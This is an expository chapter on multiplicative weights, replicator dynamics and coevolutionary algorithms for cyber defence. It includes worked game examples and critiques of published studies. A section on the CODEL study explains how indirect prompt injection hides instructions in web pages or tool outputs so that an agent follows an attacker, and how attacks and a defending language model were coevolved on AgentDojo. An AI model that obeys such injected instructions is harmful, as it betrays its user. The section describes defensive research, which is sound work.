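Freund and Schapire presented multiplicative weights as a method for playing repeated games in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), and showed in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (1999) that its guarantee holds against any opponent. This matters in security because ordinary machine learning assumes that future data will resemble the training data, and attackers who respond to a defence break that assumption. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that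 guarantees based on this assumption fail when an algorithm's decisions change its surroundings, as when a forecast of congestion leads operators to reroute traffic.

However, regret leaves out deterrence, which may be the main benefit of a defence, because it compares the agent only with fixed actions against the attacks that took place. Suppose attacks come in a quarter of rounds. Always defending and never defending both average −2.5, so an agent that also averages −2.5 has no regret. But a defender known to defend slightly more than 5/6 of the time would make attacking unprofitable, and if attackers then stayed away, that defender would average about −1.7.

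### Two agents that both use the rule

Now suppose the attacker runs the same rule, also with η = 0.1, and each side sees the other's exact probability. Each round, the log-odds of defending, ln(x/(1 − x)), change by η(8y − 2), and the log-odds of attacking change by η(4 − 4.8x).

Under the replicator equation, these two quantities follow a closed loop, one of the contour lines of V described earlier. When the axes are the log-odds, this loop is convex. Each discrete round moves the pair in a straight line along the tangent to its current loop. Because a tangent to a convex loop lies outside it, every round ends on a larger loop.

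Near the mixed point, each lap of 63 rounds widens the loop by about 37%, as in the crude simulation of the replicator equation described earlier. The widening here is the agents' actual behaviour, whereas in that simulation it was a numerical error. A smaller step slows the spiral but does not stop it. With η = 0.01, each lap still widens the loop by about 3%.

Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that this happens in every game where the players' payoffs add up to a constant and the equilibrium mixes all the actions. The numerical game isn't constant-sum, but rescaling the attacker's payoffs gives it the same dynamics as a game that is, and the proof allows the two sides to use different step sizes. For any threshold, however small, at least one action's probability is eventually below it. In two-player games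 with a single such equilibrium and small enough steps, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall almost to zero and recover. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently found the same outward movement and showed that it can persist even when the steps shrink over time.

The averages behave much better. Adding up the defender's updates over N rounds gives

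average attack probability = 1/4 + (change in the defender's log-odds)/(8ηN)

If x goes from 0.5 to 0.999 over 1,000 rounds, its log-odds change by 6.9, so the average attack probability is 0.259. The same argument applies to the average defence probability. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states the general rule that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies converge to an equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

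With a fixed step, the usual regret bound for multiplicative weights guarantees only that the average strategies come close to equilibrium. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved that the averages converge exactly in two-by-two games under gradient descent, a related rule, even with a fixed step. Each cycle around the equilibrium moves the accumulated payoffs outwards by a roughly constant amount, and wider cycles take proportionally longer. The players therefore complete about √N cycles in N rounds, so regret grows only as √N, which is slow enough for the averages to converge.

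An agent whose strategy is good on average may still have almost stopped defending when the next surge of attacks begins. One remedy is optimistic multiplicative weights, which replaces the latest payoff in the update with a simple forecast of the next one, twice the latest payoff minus the previous one. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, showed that under this rule the strategies themselves, and not only their averages, converge in zero-sum games. In the numerical game with η = 0.1, strategies near the mixed point then get about 0.5% closer to it each round. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) presents more recent work on finding variants that converge.

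A defender can't choose the attacker's rule, though. If only the defender uses the optimistic version, small loops in the numerical game stay about the same size.

Real agents also see sampled actions instead of exact probabilities. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that play then concentrates near states in which each side almost always takes one action, although regret in an experiment still grew roughly as √N.

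### Choices a designer has to make

The pseudocode requires a payoff for every action, including those the agent did not take. If the agent can tell whether an attack occurred, it can look up the missing payoff in its table, as in the worked example. But an undefended server may have no sensor to record the attack.

An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took can estimate the payoffs of all its actions with the method in *HyperArm Bandit Optimization* (2025). It divides the observed payoff by the probability of taking that action and sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. Dividing by the probability makes the estimates correct on average, because it gives more weight to the payoffs of actions the agent rarely takes. The resulting algorithm is called Exp3.

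Individual estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose x = 0.5 and an attack occurs. If the agent defends, it observes −4, estimates −8 for defending and 0 for not defending, and lowers x to 0.31. If it doesn't defend, it observes −10, estimates −20 for not defending, and raises x to 0.88. The average change in log-odds is +0.6, the same as before, but half the time the agent becomes less likely to defend after correctly defending.

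This noise makes learning slower. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) gives a regret limit for Exp3 that grows with √(NK ln K) over N rounds with K possible actions, compared with √(N ln K) for an agent that sees every payoff. With ten possible actions, an Exp3 agent therefore needs roughly ten times as many rounds to reach the same average regret as an agent that sees every payoff.

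The right step size depends on the units of the payoffs, because only the product of step size and payoff affects the update. It also depends on how long the contest lasts, which a defender rarely knows. In theory, shrinking the step over time removes the need to know this, but it makes an agent that has been running for a long time slow to react to a new kind of attack.

A long quiet period causes a similar problem. After 100 quiet rounds at η = 0.1, the log-odds of defending fall from 0 to −20, so x falls to about two in a billion. When attacks resume, it takes 34 consecutive attacked rounds before the agent defends more often than not.

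Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum probability for each action. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes how Exp3 does this by having the agent choose uniformly at random a fraction γ of the time. With γ = 0.1 and two actions, neither probability falls below 0.05, and no estimate exceeds 20 times the observed payoff.

The floor's effect depends on where the designer puts it. Adding random choices on top of the weights leaves the agent's memory at −20, so it would still defend only about 5% of the time for most of those 34 rounds. If the agent instead resets the stored probability to 0.05 whenever it falls lower, five attacked rounds are enough, but the agent loses an average of 0.1 per quiet round to defence it doesn't need.

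Some actions shouldn't have a floor. Few owners would accept an agent that isolates a hospital's network once every 20 rounds, or switches off a vital protection, just to keep its estimates current. A designer can leave such actions out of the random choices, but then the agent learns little about them unless it has a simulator or a reliable payoff table.

Forgetting is another way to keep an agent responsive. Before each update, the agent multiplies the logarithm of every weight by 1 − φ, so old payoffs gradually lose influence. With φ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the log-odds of defending can't fall below −4 however long the agent goes without an attack, and x passes one half after six rounds with attacks.

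Forgetting also damps the spiral. If both sides in the numerical game use η = 0.1 and φ = 0.02, probabilities that start near the rest point spiral inwards to x = 0.87 and y = 0.30. Attacks are then more frequent than at the Nash equilibrium (y = 0.25) because agents with short memories keep making mistakes.

Neither choice solves the problem of changing payoffs. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies payoffs that repeat on a schedule, as they might between office hours and nights. Under a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, average payoffs still converge to the average values of the changing games, but average strategies may not converge, even when the equilibrium stays the same throughout the schedule.

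### Smart meters that share a limited encryption budget

*Evolutionary Game for Confidentiality in IoT-enabled Smart Grids* (Boudko, Aursand and Abie, 2020) applies the replicator equation to a network of electricity meters. The meters pass readings to collectors, which pass them to a head-end system at the utility company. An eavesdropper could learn about customers' habits from this data, but the devices lack the computing power to encrypt everything. The aim is for the nodes to choose the most profitable protection as attackers adapt. The payoffs come from an earlier model without adaptation, in Ismail and colleagues' *A game theoretical analysis of data confidentiality attacks on smart-grid AMI*.

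Node i holds data worth w_i, encrypts a fraction x_i of it and faces attacks at rate y_i. An attacker can intercept the data at the node itself or at its parent, the next node up. Writing y_parent for the attack rate there, the payoffs are:

attacker: sum over nodes of w_i(y_i + y_parent)(1 − x_i) − 0.2w_i·y_i

defender: −(sum over nodes of w_i(y_i + y_parent)(1 − x_i) + 0.05w_i·x_i)

The attack rates can add up to at most 1, and the defence rates to at most 1, 2 or 3, depending on the scenario.

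A strategy in this model is a complete allocation of the budget across the network. The program stores a probability for every possible allocation. In each generation, it raises the probability of allocations with above-average payoffs using the linear form of the update, then adds a random term. Since this can produce negative probabilities, the program applies a positive minimum and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The minimum is there for numerical reasons, and the paper doesn't give its size.

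The case study has 15 nodes. The simulated rates included:

| Node | Data value | Attack rate, defence budget 1 | Defence rate, budget 1 | Defence rate, budget 2 | Defence rate, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-end system | 33 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Larger collector | 18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Smaller collector | 15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| One of the outer meters | 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

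With a budget of 1, about half of the protection goes to the head-end system. The larger collector gets the largest share of the second unit of budget, and the smaller collector gets the largest share of the third. Boudko and colleagues report that the simulations settled after about 80 to 90 generations and conclude that the resulting strategy is evolutionarily stable.

The reported rates contradict that conclusion. Under the paper's own payoff formula with a defence budget of 1, an attacker who followed the average rates would earn 22.7, while one who put the whole budget into attacking the head-end system would earn 40.7, so attackers would have a strong reason to change. The Nash equilibrium for these payoffs puts 82% of the defence on the head-end system, 18% on the larger collector and none on the outer meters. The replicator equation alone would not settle at this equilibrium either,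 because it is a mixed equilibrium in a game between two populations. The random term or the correction step may be keeping the rates steady, or the rates may be averages over the run.

The method also scales badly. If each node has four possible levels of attack, from none to full, an attacker with a budget of 1 has 816 possible allocations. With 11 levels, the number is about 3.3 million. In the published version of the study, the researchers report removing some outer meters to keep the number of strategies manageable. They suggest using machine learning to get round this problem. They leave for future work both tests on real networks and the study of networks whose connections change.

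An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Boudko and Abie's *Adaptive Cybersecurity Framework for Healthcare Internet of Things* (2019), used a similar model for six parts of a healthcare network, each with four levels of protection. The simulation settled after about 160 generations. The printed equations have the wrong sign, so they would favour strategies with below-average payoffs, although the code may have been correct.

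Both studies simulate attackers and defenders in one program with access to every payoff. A meter in a home would have to estimate those payoffs itself, and eavesdropping on a wireless link may leave no trace. If the intrusion detection system missed a successful attack, the meter would record a round with no attack and learn to encrypt less.

### Predicting a persistent attacker on a power network

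Hasan, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Cyber Defense Remediation against Advanced Persistent Threat in Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a different rule, logit quantal response dynamics. If an action has an expected payoff U and a current probability p, its probability changes at the rate

p′ = exp(ςU)/(sum of exp(ςU) over all actions) − p

The first term is a target, and p moves towards it at a rate equal to the gap. The rationality parameter ς controls how sharply the target favours better actions. At ς = 0 the target gives all actions equal probability, and as ς grows it approaches a best response. Unlike the replicator equation, the formula does not multiply by the current probability, so an action whose probability has fallen to zero can return. An agent that uses multiplicative weights with forgetting has the same rest points if η/φ = ς.

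The case study recreates an attack by Industroyer, malware that cut off power to a fifth of Kyiv for an hour in December 2016. The researchers built a test network with known vulnerabilities, containing office computers, a web server and two servers that control electrical substations. They used software to map the possible attack routes, then chose three attacks and three remedies along the most critical route. Each cell in the payoff table gives the defender's payoff first.

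| | Close unused ports | Block unwanted addresses | Install patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan ports | 0.06, 0.16 | −0.15, 0.16 | −0.3, 0.16 |
| Denial of service | −0.2, 0.24 | 0.39, 0.24 | −0.3, 0.24 |
| Execute malicious code | −0.2, 0.4 | −0.15, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.4 |

For ς = 5, which the paper treats as medium rationality, the dynamics settle at these probabilities:

- Attacker: 17% port scan, 26% denial of service, 57% malicious code.
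- Defender: 9% closing ports, 18% blocking addresses, 73% patching.

The starting probabilities affect only how long this takes. The text once gives the probability of patching as 57%, but that is the attacker's probability for malicious code.

Against the predicted attacks, patching every time earns the defender 0.27 on average, compared with 0.18 for the mixture that Hasan and colleagues call optimal. Randomising could be worthwhile if it discouraged attackers, but in this table the attacker's payoff is the same whatever the defender does, and even a successful patch leaves the attacker with the full 0.4. The logit formula describes how a fallible defender might behave, and a defender who has the payoff table has no reason to choose actions that way.

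The attacker therefore doesn't adapt to the defence. Its probabilities are determined by three fixed numbers and ς, and they approach their final values at the same rate for every ς. The paper reports that play settles in about four steps at ς = 10 and six at ς = 5, but the attacker's equation cannot cause such a speed-up.

Doubling ς from 5 to 10 raises the predicted probability of malicious code from 57% to 77%, so the forecast depends heavily on a value that the researchers assumed. They plan to estimate it from network logs later. As with selection intensity κ, ς can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs.

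The choice of actions is also questionable. The paper describes scanning, compromising the web server and taking over a control server as successive stages of one campaign, but the game treats its three attacks as alternatives. A defender who sees a port scan would want to know what usually follows it. This model can't predict that, but one with several stages could.

### An attacker who knows the rule

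A deterministic rule is dangerous if an attacker discovers that an agent uses it, for instance because the software is open source. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) notes that an adversary can make a deterministic algorithm choose badly in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

An informed attacker can exploit a defender in the numerical game who always picks the action with the higher total payoff so far and leaves the server open if the totals tie. The attacker strikes when the server is open, then waits. Each attack puts defending ahead by 6, and three quiet rounds of needless defence bring the totals level again. The defender then leaves the server open, and the attacker strikes again. Every attack succeeds, and the defender loses an average of 4 per round, whereas either fixed action would have lost 2.5 per round against the same attacks.

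Against the same pattern of attacks, multiplicative weights with η = 0.1, starting at x = 0.5, loses an average of 2.65. The agent randomises, so the attacker can't tell whether a particular attack will meet a defence. No single round changes x very much, either.

Randomisation hides the agent's next action, but the attacker can still work out its probability if the agent updates on the full payoff table, because that update uses only the history of the attacker's own attacks. An attacker that stays quiet for 20 rounds lowers x from 0.5 to 0.018. It can then attack every fourth round without raising x for long, earning about 0.98 per round, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium. The defender still loses about 2.5 per round and has almost no regret, but the target is now profitable to attack, which may attract more criminals.

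In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show that, under mild conditions, an informed opponent can secure nearly its Stackelberg value against any learner whose average regret tends to zero. The Stackelberg value is the payoff a player gets by committing to a strategy in advance when the other side responds as well as it can. If the learner has only two actions, the opponent can't get more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In the numerical game, the attacker's Stackelberg value is 1, so the patient attacker's 0.98 is close to the maximum.

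With three or more actions, an opponent in some games can gain more than the Stackelberg value against multiplicative weights or Exp3 by steering the learner's running totals over time. Deng and colleagues show that a stricter standard, no swap regret, prevents this. An agent meets the standard if it would have gained little by replacing any one of its actions with another every time it used that action. A known construction turns an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one that meets the standard, and the risk of steering is a reason to use such an algorithm in an agent that chooses between patching, isolating and waiting.

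Opponents can also exploit the step size. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) calculated in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* how much an opponent who knows the rule can gain beyond the value of a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Against the replicator equation with K actions and step size η, the total gain is at most ln K/η, and playing in N discrete rounds adds at most ηN/2. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the two limits sum to 57 at η = 0.1, 74 at η = 0.01 and 37 at the best step, about 0.037. Reducing the step makes the agent's reactions harder to exploit but gives the opponent longer to benefit from the agent's early ignorance.

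Computing the best way to exploit a learning agent can be hard. Assos and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best plan in every game against a learner that always best-responds to past play. But the result doesn't cover multiplicative weights with a small step, and an attacker doesn't need the best plan to gain from exploiting the learner. Several learning agents may also be harder to exploit than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an opponent facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value.

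Exp3 offers some protection because its weights depend on the agent's own random actions as well as on the attacks, so an attacker who can't see those actions can't calculate x exactly. The attacker can still predict that a long quiet period will lower x on average. A high minimum probability of defending limits how far x can fall, but to remove the profit altogether in the numerical game, that minimum would have to be at least 5/6, which would leave the agent little to learn.

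## Evolving whole defence policies against evolving attackers

The methods described so far all choose from a fixed list of defences, so none of them can find one that isn't on it. Coevolutionary algorithms might, because they build new policies from pieces of old ones and test them against opponents that change in the same way.

The idea became popular after Hillis's work on sorting in 1990. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes how Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He also evolved a population of lists to test them on, and a list scored well when the networks failed to sort it. The lists grew harder as the networks improved, and the results were much better than with random lists. In the security version, defences replace the networks and attacks replace the lists.

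### One generation, step by step

Imagine a network with four servers, A to D, worth 10, 7, 4 and 2 to the defender. Guarding a server costs 2 and stops any attack on it. Each attacker hits one server. A defence policy is a string of four digits in which 1 marks a guarded server, so 1100 guards A and B. The defence population contains 1100, 1010 and 0000, and the three current attackers hit A, B and C. One generation then runs as follows:

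1. Score every defence by playing it against the attackers.
2. Select the better defences as parents. By average payoff, these are 1100 and 1010.
3. Recombine them. The first half of 1100 and the second half of 1010 make 1110, a policy that nobody wrote.
4. Mutate some of the offspring by flipping a random digit, which could turn 1110 into 1111.
5. Replace the weakest defences with good offspring, then repeat the steps for the attackers.

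| Defence | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | −4 | −4 | −8 | −5.3 | −8 |
| 1010 | −4 | −11 | −4 | −6.3 | −11 |
| 0000 | −10 | −7 | −4 | −7 | −10 |
| 1110 (new) | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The new policy ranks second on average payoff but first on worst-case payoff, so the choice of score affects which policies survive. A designer who expects attackers to concentrate on the weakest point should prefer the worst-case score.

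The number of contests matters too. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, compares two extremes. Two populations of 100 need 100 contests per generation if each policy meets a single opponent, and 10,000 if every policy meets every opponent. Each contest may be a slow network simulation. But single contests are unreliable. Against the attacker who hits B, for example, the empty defence 0000 outscores 1010, although 1010 does better on average. Many systems compromise by testing each policy against a handful of sampled opponents.

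### Ways to write down a policy

A real defence has to react to what it observes, and a string that only lists which servers to guard can't encode those reactions. How a policy is represented determines which reactions the evolutionary search can discover.

The simplest way to represent a policy is a table of action probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each action. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, use states such as "machine suspicious" and actions such as "restore". In one version, the tables for a whole team have 180 entries with four possible values each. That gives about 10¹⁰⁸ combinations, far too many to list as strategies in a replicator model. Mutation is easy because almost any change to a table produces another usable table. However, a person has to define the states, and the policy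 can't react to a distinction that the states leave out.

Grammatical evolution writes program code instead. A grammar specifies which statements are legal, and a list of whole numbers determines which options to pick. In the usual scheme, the algorithm divides each number by how many options there are and uses the remainder to choose one. The defenders' grammar in Hemberg and colleagues' study offers eight actions, so 21 leaves a remainder of 5 and selects "remove", while 22 leaves 6 and selects "deploy decoy". The result might be a rule that restores a machine if it contains any files created with administrator rights. People can read such rules, and the program can grow as long as necessary. However, changing an early number can alter the meaning of all the later ones, so a small mutation may disrupt the whole policy.

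Neural networks can handle many observations at once, but they make the search larger and the policy hard to inspect. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated defender that observes 52 bits and has 52 useful actions. A network that connects them through a single layer of 64 units has 6,772 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm can mutate a network's weights directly, as Kade Heckel did for cyber defence in 2023, but most random changes to a working network make it worse.

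The same 2024 paper evolves behaviour trees, which break a decision into small named steps. At every time step the program reads the tree from left to right. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and fails if any branch fails, while a "fallback" node tries its branches until one succeeds. A tree might check whether the attacker has changed strategy, pick a new defence strategy if so, and then choose between analysing, deploying a decoy and repairing. An operator can see which branch is active. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a later extension that also checks for anomalies while the agent runs.

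Potteiger and colleagues evolved their trees in a substitute for a network simulator that needs less compute, a game in which a fire spreads through ten connected points. A tree scored higher for seeing more of the network and lower for fire damage and for its own size. After five trials of 200 generations, the best tree scored −19.45, the same as a tree designed by an expert. Evolution assembled it from building blocks that people had already chosen. In the full simulator, the finished agent did 39% better than an earlier challenge winner against an attacker who switched strategy partway through. That gain came from a separately trained component that detected the switch, because the agent did slightly worse than the winner against attackers who kept to one strategy. All the attackers followed scripts, so they did not coevolve with the defender.

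All of these representations are still limited by a fixed list, but the list now contains building blocks instead of whole strategies. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) gave simulated attackers a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one. Recombining the original actions could not have produced this exploit, so someone had to add it before attackers could learn to use it and defenders could learn to respond.

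### How coevolution goes wrong

Evolving attackers and defenders against each other usually fails to produce the hoped-for arms race in which both sides keep improving. In the four-server network, suppose every attacker hits A. The best defence is then 1000, which guards only A. Attackers do better by moving to B, and the best defence becomes 0100, because guarding A now wastes 2. Attackers then return to A, and the defence returns to 1000. Each generation adapts to its current opponents, so the hundredth defence is no better than the first. A defender guarding both servers (1100) would lose 4 whichever one was attacked, whereas a defender guarding the wrong one loses 9 or 12. Selection nevertheless discards 1100 in both phases, because a single guard loses less against the current attack.

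This is cycling, the same problem as in the numerical game. Forgetting is a related problem, but it can happen without a cycle, and even when the defence carries no penalty. If nobody attacks a certain weakness for a long time, selection stops preserving the code that covers it, and random mutations accumulate there. In Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's work, each bit has a 0.5% chance per generation of being replaced by a random bit. At that rate, a rule that depends on five particular bits has only about a 15% chance of being intact after 200 generations without selection, so the defence will probably be gone if an attacker then revives the old attack.

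Progress also stops if one side becomes too strong. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate this with a game in which each player is a string of 100 bits and the string with more ones wins. Two populations of 25 start with all zeros. When mutation treats both sides equally, competition drives both up to 100 ones. When mutation favours ones on one side and zeros on the other, the favoured side eventually gets so far ahead that all its members win every contest. Members of the same population then score equally, so selection cannot favour the better strings, even though every string could still improve. Mutation alone then moves the favoured population towards 75 ones and the other towards 25.

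The same thing happened in CANDLES, an early system that coevolved attackers and defenders in an abstract network simulation. *Coevolutionary Agent-Based Network Defense Lightweight Event System (CANDLES)* (Rush, 2015) presented it as a proof of concept. Each side had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. When weak attackers faced a strong defence that didn't change, they never gained a foothold, so small improvements in their methods did not raise their scores and selection could not build on them. The search had failed to test the defence, but a designer might conclude from that run that the defence was secure. CANDLES also evolved only part of a policy, because attackers could acquire new tools and targets but always used them according to the same plan.

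Finally, a policy's score depends on its opponents as well as on the policy itself. In the four-server network, 0000 averages −7 against attackers who hit A, B and C. If the whole attacker population shifts to D, the same policy scores −2 and beats every alternative that guards a server at a cost of 4 or more. A graph of the best defence score in each generation would jump from −5.3 to −2, although the new best policy protects no servers. Scores can also stay flat while both sides improve.

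### Archives, varied opponents and fixed tests

The standard remedy for cycling and forgetting is an archive of earlier opponents. If the four-server defences face both an old attacker on A and the current one on B, 1000 averages −5.5 and 0100 averages −7. The policy that selection kept discarding, 1100, has the best average at −4.

The simplest archive, the hall of fame, stores the best member of every generation. It grows without limit, so later versions keep only opponents that provide information the others don't. Garcia, Lugo and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Coevolutionary Archive Based Genetic Algorithms on Cyber Defense Networks*, compared several archive methods on three simulated networks. They found that algorithms without a guarantee of steady improvement could still produce good defences, which matters when a strict archive would take up most of the available computing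 time. An archive also makes defenders keep using resources to stop attacks that may never return.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested archives of past opponents in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model writes and edits the programs, and each round evolves a new one to defeat all the previous champions together. This is simpler than policy-space response oracles, which calculate a mixture of earlier opponents to train against. Programs from a single round, with one opponent, each defeated only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. Almost every human-written program lost to or drew with at least one evolved program, so the search had found many specialists but no generalist. Later rounds, with more past opponents, produced programs that did better against the human-written set,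 which they had never faced in training.

Kumar and colleagues also keep the opponents varied within each round. Their algorithm sorts programs into cells by how much memory they touch and how many processes they start, and a new program competes only with the occupant of its cell. A mediocre program with unusual behaviour can therefore survive and later become the ancestor of a strong one. Other researchers spread the populations over a grid, where individuals meet only their neighbours, or evolve several populations that never interbreed.

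When one side pulls too far ahead, a designer can change what selection rewards. Reduced virulence scores an attacker who wins a fraction q of its contests as 2q/k − q²/k², where k is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At k = 0.75, an attacker who wins three quarters of the time scores 1, while one who wins every time scores 0.89. Selection then favours attackers who sometimes lose, which gives defenders opponents they can learn from. But real criminals don't hold back, so a defence trained this way still needs a test against the strongest attackers available. The formula is also useless once every attacker wins every contest, because they all receive the same score.

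When the gap between the populations' average scores widens, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own method replaces some of the leading side's best members with its worst and does the reverse for the trailing side. In their bit-string game, the method kept the populations engaged more reliably than an automatic version of reduced virulence and found solutions of similar quality.

Measuring progress requires opponents that stay the same. CANDLES played champions from each generation against champions from all the others to distinguish lasting improvement from cycling. The RIVALS framework, which O'Reilly and colleagues describe in their 2020 review, collects attacks and defences from many runs, plays them all against each other, and ranks them by several criteria, including worst-case performance. It can also use attacks and defences that played no part in the search. Such a test set has to stay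 out of training, because a search that selects for test scores will overfit to it as it would to any other fixed opponent.

### Coevolving teams in CAGE Challenge 4

Hemberg and colleagues applied these ideas to CAGE Challenge 4, a detailed network simulation that runs in the simulator CybORG. Five blue agents defend parts of a network against red agents that enter through a contractor's machines or phishing emails. Blue loses points and red gains when ordinary users can't do their work, even if a defender's own action is the cause. A perfect defence scores 0. The original challenge trains only the defenders, so the researchers extended it to let the attackers learn as well.

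They compared four search methods:

- an evolution strategy, which makes small random changes to a table of probabilities;
- a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a table with four possible values per entry;
- grammatical evolution, which produces code;
- grammatical evolution in which a language model rewrites the code in place of random mutation.

The researchers used each method to train blue teams against a fixed red team, red teams against a fixed blue team, and both sides together. Each population had 10 teams and evolved for at least 20 generations, with six trials of each design. Each contest lasted 75 steps and was run twice. When both sides evolved, every blue team faced every red team, so a generation took 100 pairings instead of 10.

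Against the fixed red team, the first random batch of blue teams always contained one with the perfect score of 0, so the training task was too easy to show whether evolution can improve a defence. Red's scores, by contrast, kept rising against the fixed blue team, and the genetic algorithm did better than the evolution strategy. Attackers represented as code scored far higher than those represented as tables, possibly because tables are too limited to express good attacks.

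When both sides evolved, their scores peaked lower than in one-sided training and fluctuated more. With the evolution strategy, blue rarely reached 0. With grammatical evolution, the two sides' scores showed signs of oscillating. Both sides could do worse, even though one side's loss is the other's gain, because each now faced an opponent that closed the weaknesses it had learned to exploit, which a fixed opponent never does. Any defender should expect lower scores against attackers who adapt, so these scores don't mean that coevolution produced worse defences, and it may have produced better ones.

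To find out, the researchers could have played both groups of champions against attackers that neither had met, but they left this test for future work. Ten teams and 20 generations are enough to show that changing opponents disturb the scores, since this happened with all four methods, but too few to tell a lasting cycle from a temporary swing. The graphs also leave out the variation among the six trials, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, note that researchers usually summarise independent runs with medians, ranges and confidence intervals, and recommend stating the total search budget. Both would help here, the second because coevolution used ten times as many pairings per generation as one-sided training.

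Red teams evolved with the language model scored lower than those from ordinary grammatical evolution, and coevolution with the model lowered scores on both sides. Most of the model's edits were valid code, 92% with GPT-3.5 and 99% with Phi-4, but they weren't necessarily sensible. The first prompts led the model to call functions that didn't exist. Edits became meaningful only after the researchers supplied the grammar, asked for larger changes and told the model to act as a cyber security expert. Both models are now several generations old, so a current one might do much better.

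### Coevolution against prompt injection

A more recent study, *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), compares frozen and adapting opponents directly. It trains a language model to resist indirect prompt injection without abandoning the user's task. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user.

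In each round, a search program first looks for injections that still work on the current defender, favouring those that take effect only after several normal-looking steps. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the defender, which earns 2 points for recognising and refusing an attack and loses 8 for obeying it. Separately, the defender earns 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

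Yang and colleagues ran the process with both the attacker and the defence evolving, then with each held fixed in turn. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

| What changes | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% in the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, eventually 0% |
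| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The 0% attack success rate for the defender trained on frozen attacks covers only attacks it had already seen in training. On a common test, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against this defender, compared with 4.2% against the coevolved one. The coevolved defender also completed more tasks safely while under attack (83.1% compared with 76.2%) and more tasks when there was no attack. Since 36.4% of attacks succeeded against the untrained model, training on frozen attacks provides most of the protection, and coevolution more than halves the remaining success rate.

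The benefit seems to extend to new attacks. On two other test suites, which adapt their injections to the defence they face, attacks succeeded against the coevolved defender 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the best rival defence on each suite. However, both suites are built on AgentDojo's tasks, and the coevolved defender was compared with other researchers' defences, not with its own static version. The results show that the whole method works well, but not how much coevolution contributes to its performance on unfamiliar attacks.

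The process is also only loosely coevolutionary, since there is one defender rather than a population, and the attacker is a search tree that records which approaches have worked. This record is a kind of archive, but its scores can become outdated. An approach that succeeded in 8 of its first 10 attempts must fail 30 times in a row against an improved defender before its recorded success rate falls to 20%. The search includes an incentive to explore less-tried options, which should reduce the problem.

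The coevolved defender saw new attacks every round, so it may have improved because of their number and variety rather than because they adapted to its weaknesses. The run with a frozen defender produced many strong attacks that had never adapted to a learning opponent. Training a new defender on as many of these as the coevolved defender saw would separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues used them to build another test set instead.

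## Why reinforcement learning and evolutionary dynamics share equations

The replicator equation also describes some very simple reinforcement learners, which are not part of a population and see only the reward for the action they took. Börgers and Sarin proved this for a learning rule that John Cross proposed in 1973, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997).

### Cross's rule

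A Cross learner stores a probability for each action and nothing else. After taking an action and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, it moves that action's probability towards 1 by a fraction ηr of the remaining distance, where η is the step size. It shrinks every other probability by the same fraction. For a defender who defends with probability x:

- after defending, x rises by ηr(1 − x);
- after not defending, x falls by ηrx.

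The first case has probability x and an average reward of f_D, and the second has probability 1 − x and an average reward of f_N. The expected change in x is therefore

x · ηf_D(1 − x) − (1 − x) · ηf_N·x = ηx(1 − x)(f_D − f_N)

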